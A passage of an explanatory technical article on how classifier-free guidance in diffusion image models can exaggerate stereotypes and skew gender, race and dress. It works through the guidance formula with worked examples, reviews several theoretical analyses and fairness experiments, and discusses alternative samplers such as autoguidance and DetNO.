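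Developers use guidance because pictures made without it tend to look incoherent and follow the prompt poorly. Ho and Salimans measured its effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with two scores. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception Score rises when a classifier can recognise the images confidently. For their larger model, FID improved from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at w = 1.3, then worsened to 21.5 at w = 5. The Inception Score kept rising, from 82 without guidance to 421 at w = 5. Strong guidance therefore made the pictures much easier to recognise, but made the set as a whole less like real photographs than it was without guidance. Ho and Salimans warn that losing variety may do harm where some parts of the data are underrepresented.

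### The idealised target

The network's noise prediction is also an estimate of a slope. It indicates which small changes to a noisy picture would make it more probable:

ε(x,c) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(x|c)

Here σ is the noise level and ∇ is the slope with respect to the picture. Putting this expression, and the matching one for the empty prompt, into the guidance formula gives

ε̂ ≈ −σ ∇ log [p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)]

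If sampling worked exactly as this suggests, it would draw images with probability proportional to the expression in square brackets. We can rewrite that expression as

p(x|c) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^(w−1)

Guidance multiplies an image's ordinary probability for the prompt by a ratio that is large when the image is much more common for this prompt than in general. Ho and Salimans call the ratio an implicit classifier because, by Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the prompt given the image. Guidance therefore favours images from which someone could easily guess the prompt.

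This has the same form as Bordalo and colleagues' formula for stereotypes, with w − 1 in place of their θ. The similarity is only mathematical, and the comparison sets differ slightly because p(x) also includes the group's own images.

### Which features gain from guidance

Suppose red hair appears in 10% of the pictures for "an Irish person" and in 1% of all pictures, and that the pictures don't differ in any other relevant way. At w = 2, the weights are

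red hair: 0.10² / 0.01 = 1

other hair: 0.90² / 0.99 ≈ 0.82

Red hair's share is therefore 1 / 1.82, or about 55%. The table compares this with plain sharpening, which raises p(x|c) to the power w and does not use p(x).

| Guidance scale w | Red hair, idealised guidance | Red hair, plain sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 55% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.1% |

Plain sharpening makes the most common pictures even more common, so red hair almost disappears, whereas guidance makes red hair the norm even though only one in ten pictures showed it before guidance. Calling guidance "mode-seeking", meaning that it favours the most probable pictures, can therefore mislead, because it may favour a distinctive minority over a common majority.

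The numbers depend on how many categories we sort the pictures into. With the three hair colours from the earlier table on stereotypes, the same calculation puts red hair at 41% instead of 55% at w = 2, because blond hair is also distinctive and gets some of the increase. Real images differ in thousands of ways, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect better than its size.

To find which features stay the same, it helps to use odds. If a feature has share a in the prompt's images and share b in all images, then

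new odds = a/(1−a) · [ (a/(1−a)) / (b/(1−b)) ]^(w−1)

When a = b, the part in square brackets equals 1 and the odds don't change, whatever the value of w. A feature found in 90% of the group's pictures and 90% of all pictures stays at 90%. The feature becomes more common if a is larger than b and less common if a is smaller, even if most of the group's pictures have it. For example, a feature found in 60% of the group's pictures and 80% of all pictures would fall to 36% at w = 2.

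Guidance can also make small differences large. A feature that appears in 55% of images for the prompt and 50% of images overall would appear in 80% at a guidance scale of w = 7.

This fixed point holds only if the feature is unrelated to anything distinctive about the prompt's pictures. Suppose the pictures for a nationality are 20% men in turbans, 30% other men and 50% women, while all pictures are 1% men in turbans, 49% other men and 50% women. Guidance raises the share of men even though they are half of both sets, because the formula works on whole images and men in turbans are 20 times as common for the prompt as in general. Men rise to 89% of the pictures at w = 2 and to 99% at w = 3. Guidance could therefore skew gender as a side effect of exaggerating a style of dress, which is one possible explanation for the 99 men in Midjourney's Indian portraits.

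Guidance would also add to any skew the captions have already introduced. In the Veldian example, 10% of real Veldians wear the hat, but it appears in 57% of the captioned pictures. If 1% of all pictures show such a hat, guidance at only w = 1.5 would raise the 57% to 94%.

The baseline for comparison is the training collection, so guidance could exaggerate even a globally common feature if few people in the collection have it. Images without people, such as pictures of bicycles or pages of text, have little effect on this comparison because they lower the overall share of every kind of person by the same factor.

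### Why real samplers miss the target

The derivation above doesn't quite hold for noisy images, which the sampler works on for nearly the whole process. To reach the target distribution, the sampler would need a version of that distribution with noise added. The guidance formula instead adds noise to p(x|c) and p(x) separately and then combines them, which gives a different result. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculated the difference in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

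In their example, a picture is a single number. All images follow a bell curve with a variance of 2, and the images for the prompt follow one with the same centre and a variance of 1. They worked out the output distribution for two common samplers, DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which adds none after the start. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. The table applies their formulas for the variance, 2/(w+1) for the target, (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1) for DDPM and 2^(1−w) for DDIM.

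| Guidance scale w | Variance of the target | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Both samplers produce less variety than the target distribution has, and DDIM produces far less. At w = 7, DDIM's variance is one-sixteenth of the target's. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers' results often look similar in real image models, but they don't settle why.

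They also proved that, when the steps are very small, guidance with DDPM is equivalent to alternating between two kinds of step. One is an ordinary denoising step for the prompt, without guidance. The other moves the noisy picture towards a distribution like the target, but with 2w − 1 in place of w. The sampler never quite reaches that distribution because it takes only one such step before the noise level changes.

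The idealised formula indicates which way guidance pushes samples, but it can be wrong about where they end up. Researchers have tried to work out the endpoints by choosing simple distributions for p(x|c) and p(x) and tracing the sampler's path.

### Moving away from other groups

In *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assumed that each class of images forms one bell-shaped cluster and that all images together are a mixture of these clusters. Under this assumption, they proved that guiding a sample towards a class never lowers an ideal classifier's confidence that it belongs to that class, compared with an unguided sample from the same starting noise. This confidence approaches 100% as guidance gets stronger. They also proved that guidance never raises the entropy of the samples.

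When there are more than two clusters, the result about confidence requires them to lie in roughly unrelated directions. The result about entropy has no such condition, but its proof covers only DDIM. Neither result shows which pictures of the class remain. A narrower set of Indian portraits could consist of men in turbans or of women in offices, provided a classifier could easily recognise them as Indian.

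They also found an exception when three clusters lie in a line and guidance aims for the middle one. Very strong guidance with realistic step sizes can split that cluster in two. Moving away from one neighbour brings a sample closer to the other, so no direction makes the class steadily more distinct. Guidance might therefore affect a group's pictures differently if they lie between those of two other groups than if they lie at the edge.

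Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied two equally common classes that have no images in common. Every image in one class then has the same ratio p(x|c)/p(x) of 2, so the idealised target is the same for every w. The sampler still moves towards the edge of the class that is furthest from the other class.

Early in sampling, noise makes the two classes overlap, so a noisy picture is more certain to belong to the right class if it is far from the other one. Guidance therefore pushes samples away from the other class. By the time the noise has faded and all images in the class have the same ratio of conditional to unconditional probability, the samples have already moved.

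Guidance could produce caricature in the strict sense. Suppose every picture captioned "Veldian" shows the felt hat and no other picture does. The idealised target would not change the distribution of hat widths. But if a wide brim distinguishes these hats from other headwear, a guided sampler would still shift toward the widest ones. With a perfectly trained network, it would stop at the widest hat in the data. Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that if the network has even a small error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the data, which would allow hats wider than any in the training pictures.

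Their proofs cover one-dimensional data and very large w, and the predicted concentration is slow. The distance from the far edge shrinks at a rate of at most about 1/√(ln w), which falls only from 0.66 to 0.38 when w goes from 10 to 1,000. But in simulations with two separate squares of data points, the drift was already clear at w = 4. With stronger guidance, samples overshot the square and then came back, though some never did. The same overshoot appeared in a model of handwritten digits, but not in an ImageNet model guided towards tigers. The tiger pictures still kept moving away from the average of other classes as guidance increased.

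A theoretical result also casts doubt on how much the edge matters for images. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) report in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* that Pavasovic and colleagues found that the concentration at the edge vanishes in a two-cluster model with very many dimensions. Images have very many dimensions, though only a few features may separate one group's pictures from another's.

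### Exaggerating the average

A simple calculation shows how guidance could exaggerate a feature that varies by degree. Suppose hats in all pictures average 30 cm across and Veldian hats average 40 cm, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. Multiplying out the idealised target gives another bell curve with the same spread and the average

m_w = m_all + w(m_group − m_all)

At w = 3, the average hat is 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 cm wide. In this case the real sampler reaches the target exactly, because the prompt changes the network's prediction by the same amount for every picture. The hats vary as much as before, but they are all much too wide, like the "caricature only" row in the invented table near the start. A caricaturist does the same thing by tripling the difference between a politician's nose and the average nose.

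Li and colleagues studied the more general case in which the spreads also differ. Their analysis, as summarised in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), splits the effect of guidance into a shift towards the class average and a set of "contrastive" terms. These terms amplify directions of variation specific to the class and suppress those it shares with images in general.

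The idealised target shows why variety could grow in some directions and shrink in others. If the group's images have variance s² in some direction and all images have variance S², the guided variance is

1 / [w/s² − (w − 1)/S²]

Guidance reduces the group's variety when the group varies less than images in general, as in Bradley and Nakkiran's example, and increases it when the group varies more. If hats came in far more colours in Veldian pictures than elsewhere, guidance might widen the range of hat colours while making backgrounds and poses more alike. A single similarity score for the whole image could miss this.

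These analyses all treat the images for a prompt as one cluster. They can explain why a hat gets wider, but they can't show whether old men in turbans replace students in jeans, because that requires a prompt whose images form several clusters.

### Jin and colleagues' three stages

Jin and colleagues assumed that the images matching a prompt form several clusters, while all images form a single bell-shaped distribution centred at zero. Under these assumptions, they found that guided sampling passes through three stages.

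At the start of sampling, when the network can only predict an average, guidance multiplies that average by the guidance scale w. Suppose 70% of a group's pictures show office clothes, placed at +1 on a line, and 30% show the felt hat, at −1. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At w = 5, samples head towards +2, well beyond the office clothes and even further from the hat.

In the middle stage, the clusters become visible and each sample moves towards the cluster whose region it is in. Guidance speeds this up. Jin and colleagues proved that, with two clusters, the weaker one keeps its own region, which doesn't depend on w, so guidance doesn't destroy it. But few samples enter that region, because the first stage has already carried most of them elsewhere. In the last stage, guidance pulls samples within a cluster closer together, which removes fine differences.

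In this theory, guidance favors the most common kind of picture over pictures with less common features, such as a hat. The theory also predicts that strong guidance reduces differences in overall composition when applied early in sampling and differences in detail when applied late.

The researchers tested these predictions with Stable Diffusion 3.5. In one comparison they used scales of 3 and 9 and switched between them after a fifth of the steps. With strong guidance throughout or only at the start, pictures of "a man standing in front of a mirror" mostly showed a man in a dark shirt facing a tall rectangular mirror, and bicycles nearly all faced sideways. Weak early guidance gave more varied pictures. (The paper's appendix describes the two schedules the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

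To test the last stage, the researchers added small random changes to a partly finished picture and let several versions continue. With strong late guidance, the finished versions differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 at a constant w = 3. This fits the theory, but the figures come from a single prompt. The schedule with strong late guidance also turned guidance off for part of the middle, so late guidance strength was not the only difference between the two runs.

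The larger measurements fit less well with the theory, under which we would expect variety to fall steadily as guidance (w) increases. For 1,000 prompts with 16 images each, the researchers used a network's visual features to measure how much the images for each prompt differed. With ten sampling steps and constant guidance, variety was 1.07 at w = 3, 1.10 at w = 5, 1.11 at w = 7 and 1.08 at w = 9. Colour saturation doubled over the same range, so garish colours and artefacts may have raised these scores without adding meaningful variety.

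Guidance that started weak, peaked in the middle and ended weak did better, with a variety of 1.22 at w = 9. But its advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.03 when the researchers used 20 steps instead of ten, so much of it may come from the poor quality of images made in few steps. A peak after 20% of the steps gave more variety than one after 80% (1.22 against 1.16), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early guidance causes most of the loss of overall variety.

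### Magnified features and the zero-noise image

Pfrommer and colleagues also used several clusters for the prompt and one bell-shaped cloud for all images. They justified the single cloud by pointing out that real models make poor images from an empty prompt, which suggests that the network has only a coarse picture of p(x). By adding the assumptions that every cluster has the same spread as the cloud and lies equally far from its centre, they could solve for the guided distribution exactly:

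guided distribution = W(x) · (magnified clusters)

Each magnified cluster's centre is w times as far from the overall average as before, and its variance is w times as large. The exaggeration is specific to each cluster. If a nationality had one cluster of old men in turbans and another of students in jeans, guidance would exaggerate the turbans in the first and the student look in the second.

The factor W(x) works against this spread. It is largest at the image that the sampler would make if it started from no noise at all, meaning an input of all zeros, and it falls as the starting noise gets larger:

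W(x) = w^(n/2) · exp( −(w − 1)/(2w) · ‖starting noise of x‖² )

Here n is the number of dimensions, and the double bars denote the size of the noise in units of the clusters' spread. The zero-noise image is a kind of central picture for the prompt. Guidance increases the share of images that resemble it, but this effect is limited. The fraction (w − 1)/(2w) never exceeds one half, however large w is, and Pfrommer and colleagues proved that W can't become narrower than one of the original clusters.

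This limit doesn't protect rare clusters. In a one-dimensional version with two well-separated clusters of unequal size, their solution implies that a cluster's share changes as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

share at w = Φ( √w · Φ⁻¹(share at w = 1) )

An even split stays even, but a cluster that starts with 10% of the images falls to 3.5% at w = 2 and 1.3% at w = 3, and its share approaches zero as w increases further. In this version, the zero-noise image belongs to the larger cluster, so the central image is also the most common kind. With many clusters in many dimensions, the central image could be of a less common kind.

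The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a recent FLUX model and models that the researchers trained on ImageNet. They used 10,000 images for each combination of prompt and guidance scale. As guidance rose, clusters moved outwards along their own directions but showed no net movement along random directions. The researchers defined each cluster's direction by where it ended up at w = 12, so some movement along it was bound to appear. Strong guidance also thinned the clusters' outer tails, as the factor W predicts, and this change in shape is better evidence.

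They also looked for prompts that produced two kinds of picture without guidance, such as animals facing left or right, flowers of two colours, or scenes by day or night. For each prompt, they made 512 images per guidance scale and sorted them with a vision-language model. As guidance rose, the kind that matched the zero-noise image became more common, but some images of the other kind remained. The main chart shows only the five prompts with the largest increases, so it exaggerates the typical effect. None of these tests involved demographic groups, but it would be easy to repeat them with "an Indian person" and check whether the zero-noise picture is an old man in a turban.

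### Which picture wins for an identity prompt

The analyses give different answers largely because they start from different assumptions about all images, p(x).

| Analysis | Assumed shape of all images | Assumed shape of the prompt's images | What gains as guidance rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised target | Any | Any | The most distinctive pictures |
| Wu and colleagues | One cluster for each class | One cluster | Pictures that a classifier easily recognises |
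| Chidambaram and colleagues | Two classes, in the main case fully separate | One class | Pictures furthest from the other class |
| Li and colleagues | One cloud | One cloud | An exaggerated average, with class-specific variation |
| Jin and colleagues | One cloud centred at zero | Several clusters | The commonest kind of picture |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | One cloud, equally far from every cluster | Several clusters | Pictures like the zero-noise image, with magnified features |

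The effect of guidance within a group depends on whether p(x) differs between kinds of picture. If hats are much rarer than office clothes in general, dividing by p(x) strongly favours hats. If p(x) is about the same for both, the division makes little difference and guidance only sharpens the distribution, which favours whatever is most common for the prompt.

Bradley and Nakkiran give an example of the second kind. They made the distribution of all images almost uniform, while the images matching the prompt formed twelve clusters, one of which held about 48% of them. With guidance at w = 3, the samples gathered around that cluster. It was also near the middle of the others, so we can't tell from this example whether guidance favors the most common images or the most central ones.

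The two most recent theories have a similar effect because they model p(x) as a single cloud centred equally far from every cluster, so no cluster is rarer than another among images in general. In the red-hair example, this amounts to assuming that red hair is as common as all other hair colours combined. At w = 2, the idealised target would then give red hair about 1%, and Pfrommer and colleagues' solution would give it 3.5%. If red hair instead appears in 1% of all images, the idealised target gives it 55%.

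The same assumption decides the first of Jin and colleagues' stages. With the average of all images at zero, halfway between the hat at −1 and office clothes at +1, samples at w = 5 headed for +2. But suppose almost nobody outside Veldia wears the hat, so that the average of all images is close to +1. The early destination is then

1 + 5 × (0.4 − 1) = −2

Guidance now pushes samples toward the far side of the pictures with the hat, even though 70% of the group's pictures still show office clothes. It favored the most common kind of picture in the previous case and favors the most distinctive kind here, although the two cases differ only in where the average of all images lies.

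For costume and nationality, the second case seems more realistic. Turbans and sombreros are rare in photographs overall, and a network can learn that without being able to draw good pictures from an empty prompt. Early in sampling it needs only a rough average, which is much easier to learn than fine detail. Ho and Salimans found that leaving out the label for 10% or 20% of training examples worked better than leaving it out for half, so the empty-prompt prediction doesn't seem to need much training to be useful. But a coarse p(x) might miss small or unusual features, and guidance could then favour the common version of those features while exaggerating the costume.

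The 2023 Midjourney portraits can't show which account is right, because all the accounts could predict the same man in a turban. If captions mention a nationality mostly when the costume is visible, the costume may be both the most common and the most distinctive feature of the captioned pictures, and it may also appear in the zero-noise image.

A better test would use a feature that appears in a minority of the prompt's images without guidance, but more often than in images from an empty prompt. Red hair might qualify. Researchers could count how often it appears in an open model's images at w = 0, where the prompt has no effect, at w = 1, where there is no guidance, and at several higher values. If its share rises as w increases above 1, guidance favors features that are distinctive to the prompt. If its share falls, guidance favors the most common picture. Generating the zero-noise image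 for the same prompt would show whether a pull toward the most central picture explains the result better than either.

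## Experiments that change guidance and sampling

Anyone who runs an open model can change its guidance scale without retraining it, so it is fairly easy to test whether guidance causes a skew. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, did this for gender in pictures of occupations. They split the bias at guidance scale w into two parts:

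total bias = (share at w − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

They call the first part guidance bias and the second part model bias. For an ordinary model, the reference scale is w = 1, where guidance is off. Suppose women appear in 40% of a model's pictures of accountants at w = 1 and in 25% at w = 5, and the target is 50%. The total bias at w = 5 is −25 points, with −15 from guidance and −10 from the model.

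The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 klein 9B Base at five guidance scales each, using the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" for 33 occupations. For each occupation and scale, they made 100 images with each of three random seeds. They used CLIP to label the gender of the person in each image and dropped images where its confidence was below 70%.

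In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across the guidance scales. At the most skewed scale, the average occupation was 44.3 points from an even split, where 50 is the maximum. Changing the scale therefore moved the average occupation at most 15.9 points closer to an even split, so at least 28 of those 44 points were present at every scale, including w = 1. Guidance made the skew noticeably worse, but most of it was there without guidance. This fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that much of the skew already exists in the training pictures.

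The tests of the other two models probably miss part of the effect, because their lowest scales were 1.5 (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.5 (Stable Diffusion 1.5). Kim and colleagues also trained a small generator on coloured digits, where the digit stood for an occupation and red or green for a gender. At w = 1, its colour proportions were within 2 points of those in the training data. About two-thirds of the change as w increased happened between the two lowest scales they tried.

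### Shifting the empty prompt

Guidance pushes each step away from the empty-prompt prediction, so changing the empty prompt changes the direction of the push. Kim and colleagues moved its embedding along the line between "male" and "female":

E(new empty prompt) = E(∅) + α · (E(male) − E(female)) / length of that difference

Here E is the text encoder and α sets the size of the shift. A positive α makes the empty prompt more male, so guidance pushes away from men and the share of women rises. A negative α does the opposite. The researchers searched for the α that kept each occupation's share of women as constant as possible across scales.

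In FLUX.2, the average range fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the worst-scale bias fell from 44.3 to 36.0. CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, barely changed, from 28.18 to 28.17. The worst-scale bias fell from 43.0 to 36.6 in Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 32.5 to 30.8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The researchers chose each α because it gave the flattest curve, so some flattening was bound to appear. In a fairer test on Stable Diffusion 3, they picked α for each prompt using results from other prompts, plus ten trial images. The range fell from 9.9 to 8.6 points, compared with 7.8 when they searched for α directly.

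Models that developers have already balanced have the same problem. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for fairness at a guidance scale of w = 7.5, drifted by 19.3 points when the scale changed.

### Why guidance favoured men in FLUX.2

Kim and colleagues then compared results at the lowest and highest scales with US workforce statistics for the 25 occupations. Four prompt templates gave 100 occupation-template pairs, 52 for jobs held mostly by men and 48 for jobs held mostly by women.

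| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority pairs where guidance added men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority pairs where guidance added women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average increase in those male-majority pairs, points | 8.4 | 18.2 |
| Average increase in those female-majority pairs, points | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Share of women that guidance left unchanged | 61% | 63% |
| The same, after shifting the empty prompt towards "male" | 52% | 50% |

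If guidance simply amplified the majority, FLUX.2 should have added women to most of the female-majority pairs. It did so in 19 of 48.

The fixed point in the idealised guidance formula offers an explanation. If women make up 63% of the people in FLUX.2's empty-prompt pictures, the fixed point is 63%, and guidance should lower the share of women in occupations that start below it and raise the share in those that start above it. The formula predicts that an occupation with 55% women at w = 1 will fall to about a quarter women by w = 5, despite starting with a female majority, while one that starts at 70% will rise to 89%.

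The dividing line may also explain why prompt wording matters. At low guidance, the four templates sometimes gave very different shares of women for the same occupation. When those shares fell on opposite sides of the line, raising guidance moved them in opposite directions.

Two experiments support a causal reading. When Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the dividing line moved to about 50% in both models, and the gap between male and female amplification narrowed. In the coloured-digit test, they steered the same generator with each of two classifiers that had learned opposite colour biases, and the colours moved in opposite directions.

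But the researchers inferred that the empty prompt leans female from where the curves crossed, which isn't an exact measure. In the digit test, the curve crossed at 45% even though each colour made up half the training data. Counting the women in empty-prompt pictures directly would be a more independent check.

The side effect in the turban example can also move the crossing in pictures of people. If the men in a model's chef pictures wear more conspicuous chef's hats than the women, guidance can increase the share of men even when gender itself is at its fixed point.

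The workforce labels are also rough. Writers, authors and poets all get the same official figure of 66.8% women, so one statistic determines the label for 12 of the 48 female-majority pairs. Photographers count as female-majority at 50.7% women, and scientists as male-majority at 50.6% men.

The newer models lean female, which is odd because web collections usually contain more men. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have rebalanced the training data or objective. If so, raising the overall share of women could have produced more men in occupation pictures at the guidance scales people use. Neither company has published its training data, so this remains a guess. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the dividing line was below 50%, which fits Girrbach and colleagues' count of more men than women in LAION-400M.

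Guidance does not always favour the majority in the race results either. With four racial categories in Stable Diffusion 3, the mix changed by an average of 20.2 points between the two most different guidance scales. For "author", the largest group's share grew while a minority's shrank. The reverse happened for "singer" and "scientist", and two groups grew at once for "photographer". The empty-prompt shift reduced the average change only to 16.0 points.

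### Other prompts and sampler settings

A prompt that starts near the dividing line should barely respond to guidance. Rahman and colleagues found such a case in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They averaged, over many pictures, CLIP's probability that the person looked masculine. The average stayed high for a lawyer and low for a librarian, but it was close to 0.5 for a scientist across the guidance scales.

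This fits the fixed point, but the scientist result may have another explanation. An average of 0.5 can come from equal numbers of men and women or from many faces that CLIP can't classify, which could have happened here because the prompt asked for "a lab coat and goggles". To save computing time, the researchers based their final audit on a small network that predicts the scores. It estimated the largest gap from parity at 0.07 to 0.17 for the scientist, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the lawyer. The network's predictions were least accurate for the scientist at w = 20.

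Sampler settings other than guidance also change who appears. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small generators on deliberately lopsided data, such as faces where nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. With weak guidance and few sampling steps, the output could be less biased than the training data, but stronger guidance increased the bias until it exceeded that of the data.

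They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of sampling steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. That would cut the share of women by about three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The pictures' scores from a model of human preferences stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the 250-step setting produced only 673 usable images.

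Kim and colleagues attribute all bias at w = 1 to the model itself, but some of it may come from the number of sampling steps. Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the network has learned. If they are right, sampling with few steps can make a model look fairer than it is.

In Roos and colleagues' digit experiments, adding fresh noise during sampling also increased bias, but only at intermediate noise levels. They measured how often samples ended in the majority cluster. Bradley and Nakkiran instead studied variety within a single cluster, and calculated that a sampler with fresh noise kept more of it than one without. The two results are compatible, since a sampler could produce more varied images of men while producing fewer images of women.

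Guidance can also strengthen a minority attribute if the prompt's embedding contains it. Eunji Kim and colleagues used this in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which also reported that the majority grew at higher guidance scales. Their "weak guidance" method adds an attribute such as "female" to the embedding for the first tenth of the steps, then alternates between the changed embedding and the original. The name doesn't refer to a low w. The StayFair researchers rebuilt the method for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the added attribute had more effect as w rose, while at low scales the method often missed its target.

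### Testing identity prompts

These guidance experiments used occupations, coloured digits and facial attributes. They don't measure how guidance affects dress, age or setting when a prompt names a nationality.

The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who used a separate classifier to steer a generator of celebrity faces towards blond hair. The share of women varied by 39.2 percentage points across guidance scales, and higher scales produced more women. Most blond people in the training data were women, so steering towards blond hair also changed the gender of the faces, a side effect similar to the one in the turban example.

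Researchers could test identity prompts directly by extending the red-hair test proposed earlier to "an Indian person" and "a Mexican person", using a model that works with guidance off. FLUX.2 klein Base would be suitable, since Kim and colleagues ran it at w = 1. Using the same starting noise at every guidance scale would make the sets of images easier to compare. Raters who don't know the scale would record clothing, apparent age, gender and setting, with a "can't tell" option because unguided images are often messy.

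The test needs more images than most audits use. Detecting a rise in red hair from 10% to 15% takes about 700 images at each scale, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the effect. With 100 images, the margin of error around 10% is about 6 percentage points.

As a control, researchers could shift the empty prompt's embedding towards "a person in a turban", as Kim and colleagues shifted theirs towards "male". At w = 1 the empty prompt drops out of the formula, so the shift can't change anything. At higher scales it should reduce turbans. That reduction wouldn't prove that guidance had added turbans, because pushing away from turbans would remove them in any case. To show that, researchers would also need to find that turbans are more common at higher scales than at w = 1 with the ordinary empty prompt.

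### Guiding at different times or against a weaker model

Several sampling methods change one part of guidance and keep the others, so they could also be used to test whether that part causes stereotyping. Interval guidance, for example, turns guidance on only for the middle steps. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval* (2024), Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues found that this improves both the individual images and the distribution as a whole.

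Its effect on demographics should depend on when the interval starts. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) notes that coarse features, including gender, settle in the first phases of sampling. If guidance starts after that, the share of women should stay close to its value at w = 1. But in Roos and colleagues' digit experiments, the noisiest steps had little effect on bias and the intermediate ones mattered most, so an interval that covers the intermediate steps might preserve little demographic variety. Testing Kim and colleagues' 33 occupations with several starting points would help to show which steps matter most for images of people.

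Autoguidance, which Karras and colleagues introduced in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), replaces the empty prompt with a weaker model that gets the same prompt:

ε̂ = ε_weak(x,c) + w[ε(x,c) − ε_weak(x,c)]

Autoguidance compares a good and a bad model's attempts at "an Irish person", without comparing Irish people with other people. If both models give red hair to 10% of Irish people, the idealised formula leaves that share at 10%, whereas ordinary guidance at w = 2 raised it to 55% in the earlier example. If a stereotype grew under ordinary guidance but not under autoguidance, that would be good evidence that the comparison with other people matters. The test would be less clear if the weaker model drew the group differently, for example because it had learned only the most common look.

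Kim and colleagues tried a related method, perturbed-attention guidance, which gets its weaker prediction by disturbing the model's own attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women varied by only 6.4 points across scales, and bias at the worst scale was 24.8 points, compared with 32.5 for ordinary guidance. But CLIPScore fell from 27.61 to 25.38, which means the images matched their prompts less closely, and that alone may explain the lower bias. The two methods also used different scales, so the comparison is only approximate.

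Condition-annealed sampling (CADS) adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gradually removes it during sampling, so the prompt guides the overall composition loosely and the details more closely. For "an Indian person", the early noise might weaken the association with turbans, but it could also weaken the association with India.

*Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (Um and Ye, 2024) compared CADS with ordinary sampling in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With CADS, the average similarity between pictures from the same prompt fell from 0.62 to 0.55, and CLIPScore fell slightly, from 31.44 to 31.27. The ImageReward score, which predicts human preference, fell proportionally more, from 0.21 to 0.10 in a test with 10,000 captions.

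The generated images differed more from each other, but they didn't clearly capture more of the variety in real photographs. Recall, which estimates how much of a real collection the generated images cover, fell from 0.64 to 0.60 in the smaller test and stayed at 0.63 in the larger one.

### Pushing the images in a batch apart

Other methods generate several images together and push them apart. Particle Guidance and SPELL do this while the images are forming, whereas CNO and DetNO change the starting noise. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) introduced DetNO.

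DetNO first makes a rough one-step prediction of each final picture. It then builds a table of similarities, S, and adjusts the noise to increase log det S, where

Sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Here zᵢ is a simplified version of prediction i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two images the determinant is 1 − S₁₂², so it rises from 0.19 to 0.75 when their similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With more images, the determinant is also small when one is nearly a combination of the others, even if no two are alike. A second term keeps each prediction close to its original.

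Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 3 with five images per caption, so the highest possible Vendi score is 5.

| Sampler | Vendi score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 31.88 | 1.050 |
| Particle Guidance | 4.25 | 31.86 | 1.051 |
| SPELL | 4.28 | 31.84 | 1.036 |
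| CNO | 4.32 | 31.85 | 1.042 |
| DetNO | 4.40 | 31.86 | 1.011 |

DetNO increased variety the most, with almost no loss in prompt match and a small loss in predicted preference. Its second term matters for image quality. Without it, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced slightly more variety, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.11 to −0.05, and Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes produced cartoonish pictures with corrupted colours.

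All the gains are small because ordinary sampling already scores 4.25 out of 5. Yet in Lee and colleagues' examples, the same model generates nearly identical people for vague prompts. Detailed captions may rarely cause that problem, or the score may not detect it. Five portraits generated from an identity prompt could be a harder and more useful test than five pictures of a busy street.

### Whether general variety brings demographic variety

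None of the scores in the table measures variety in gender, age or dress. When a method rewards any difference, the easiest things to change may be the background, the camera angle or the main colours. DetNO's early predictions mostly contain layout and colour, which makes this more likely. Still, Lee and colleagues' examples also vary in the person's identity and clothes.

A sampler that always includes a rare group may not give it a sensible share. Suppose a model draws women in 5% of its pictures of some occupation. With ordinary sampling, about 23% of five-image batches would include at least one woman. A method that put exactly one woman in every batch would raise the share to 20% in batches of five, but leave it at 5% in batches of 20. The share would depend on the batch size rather than on any reference population.

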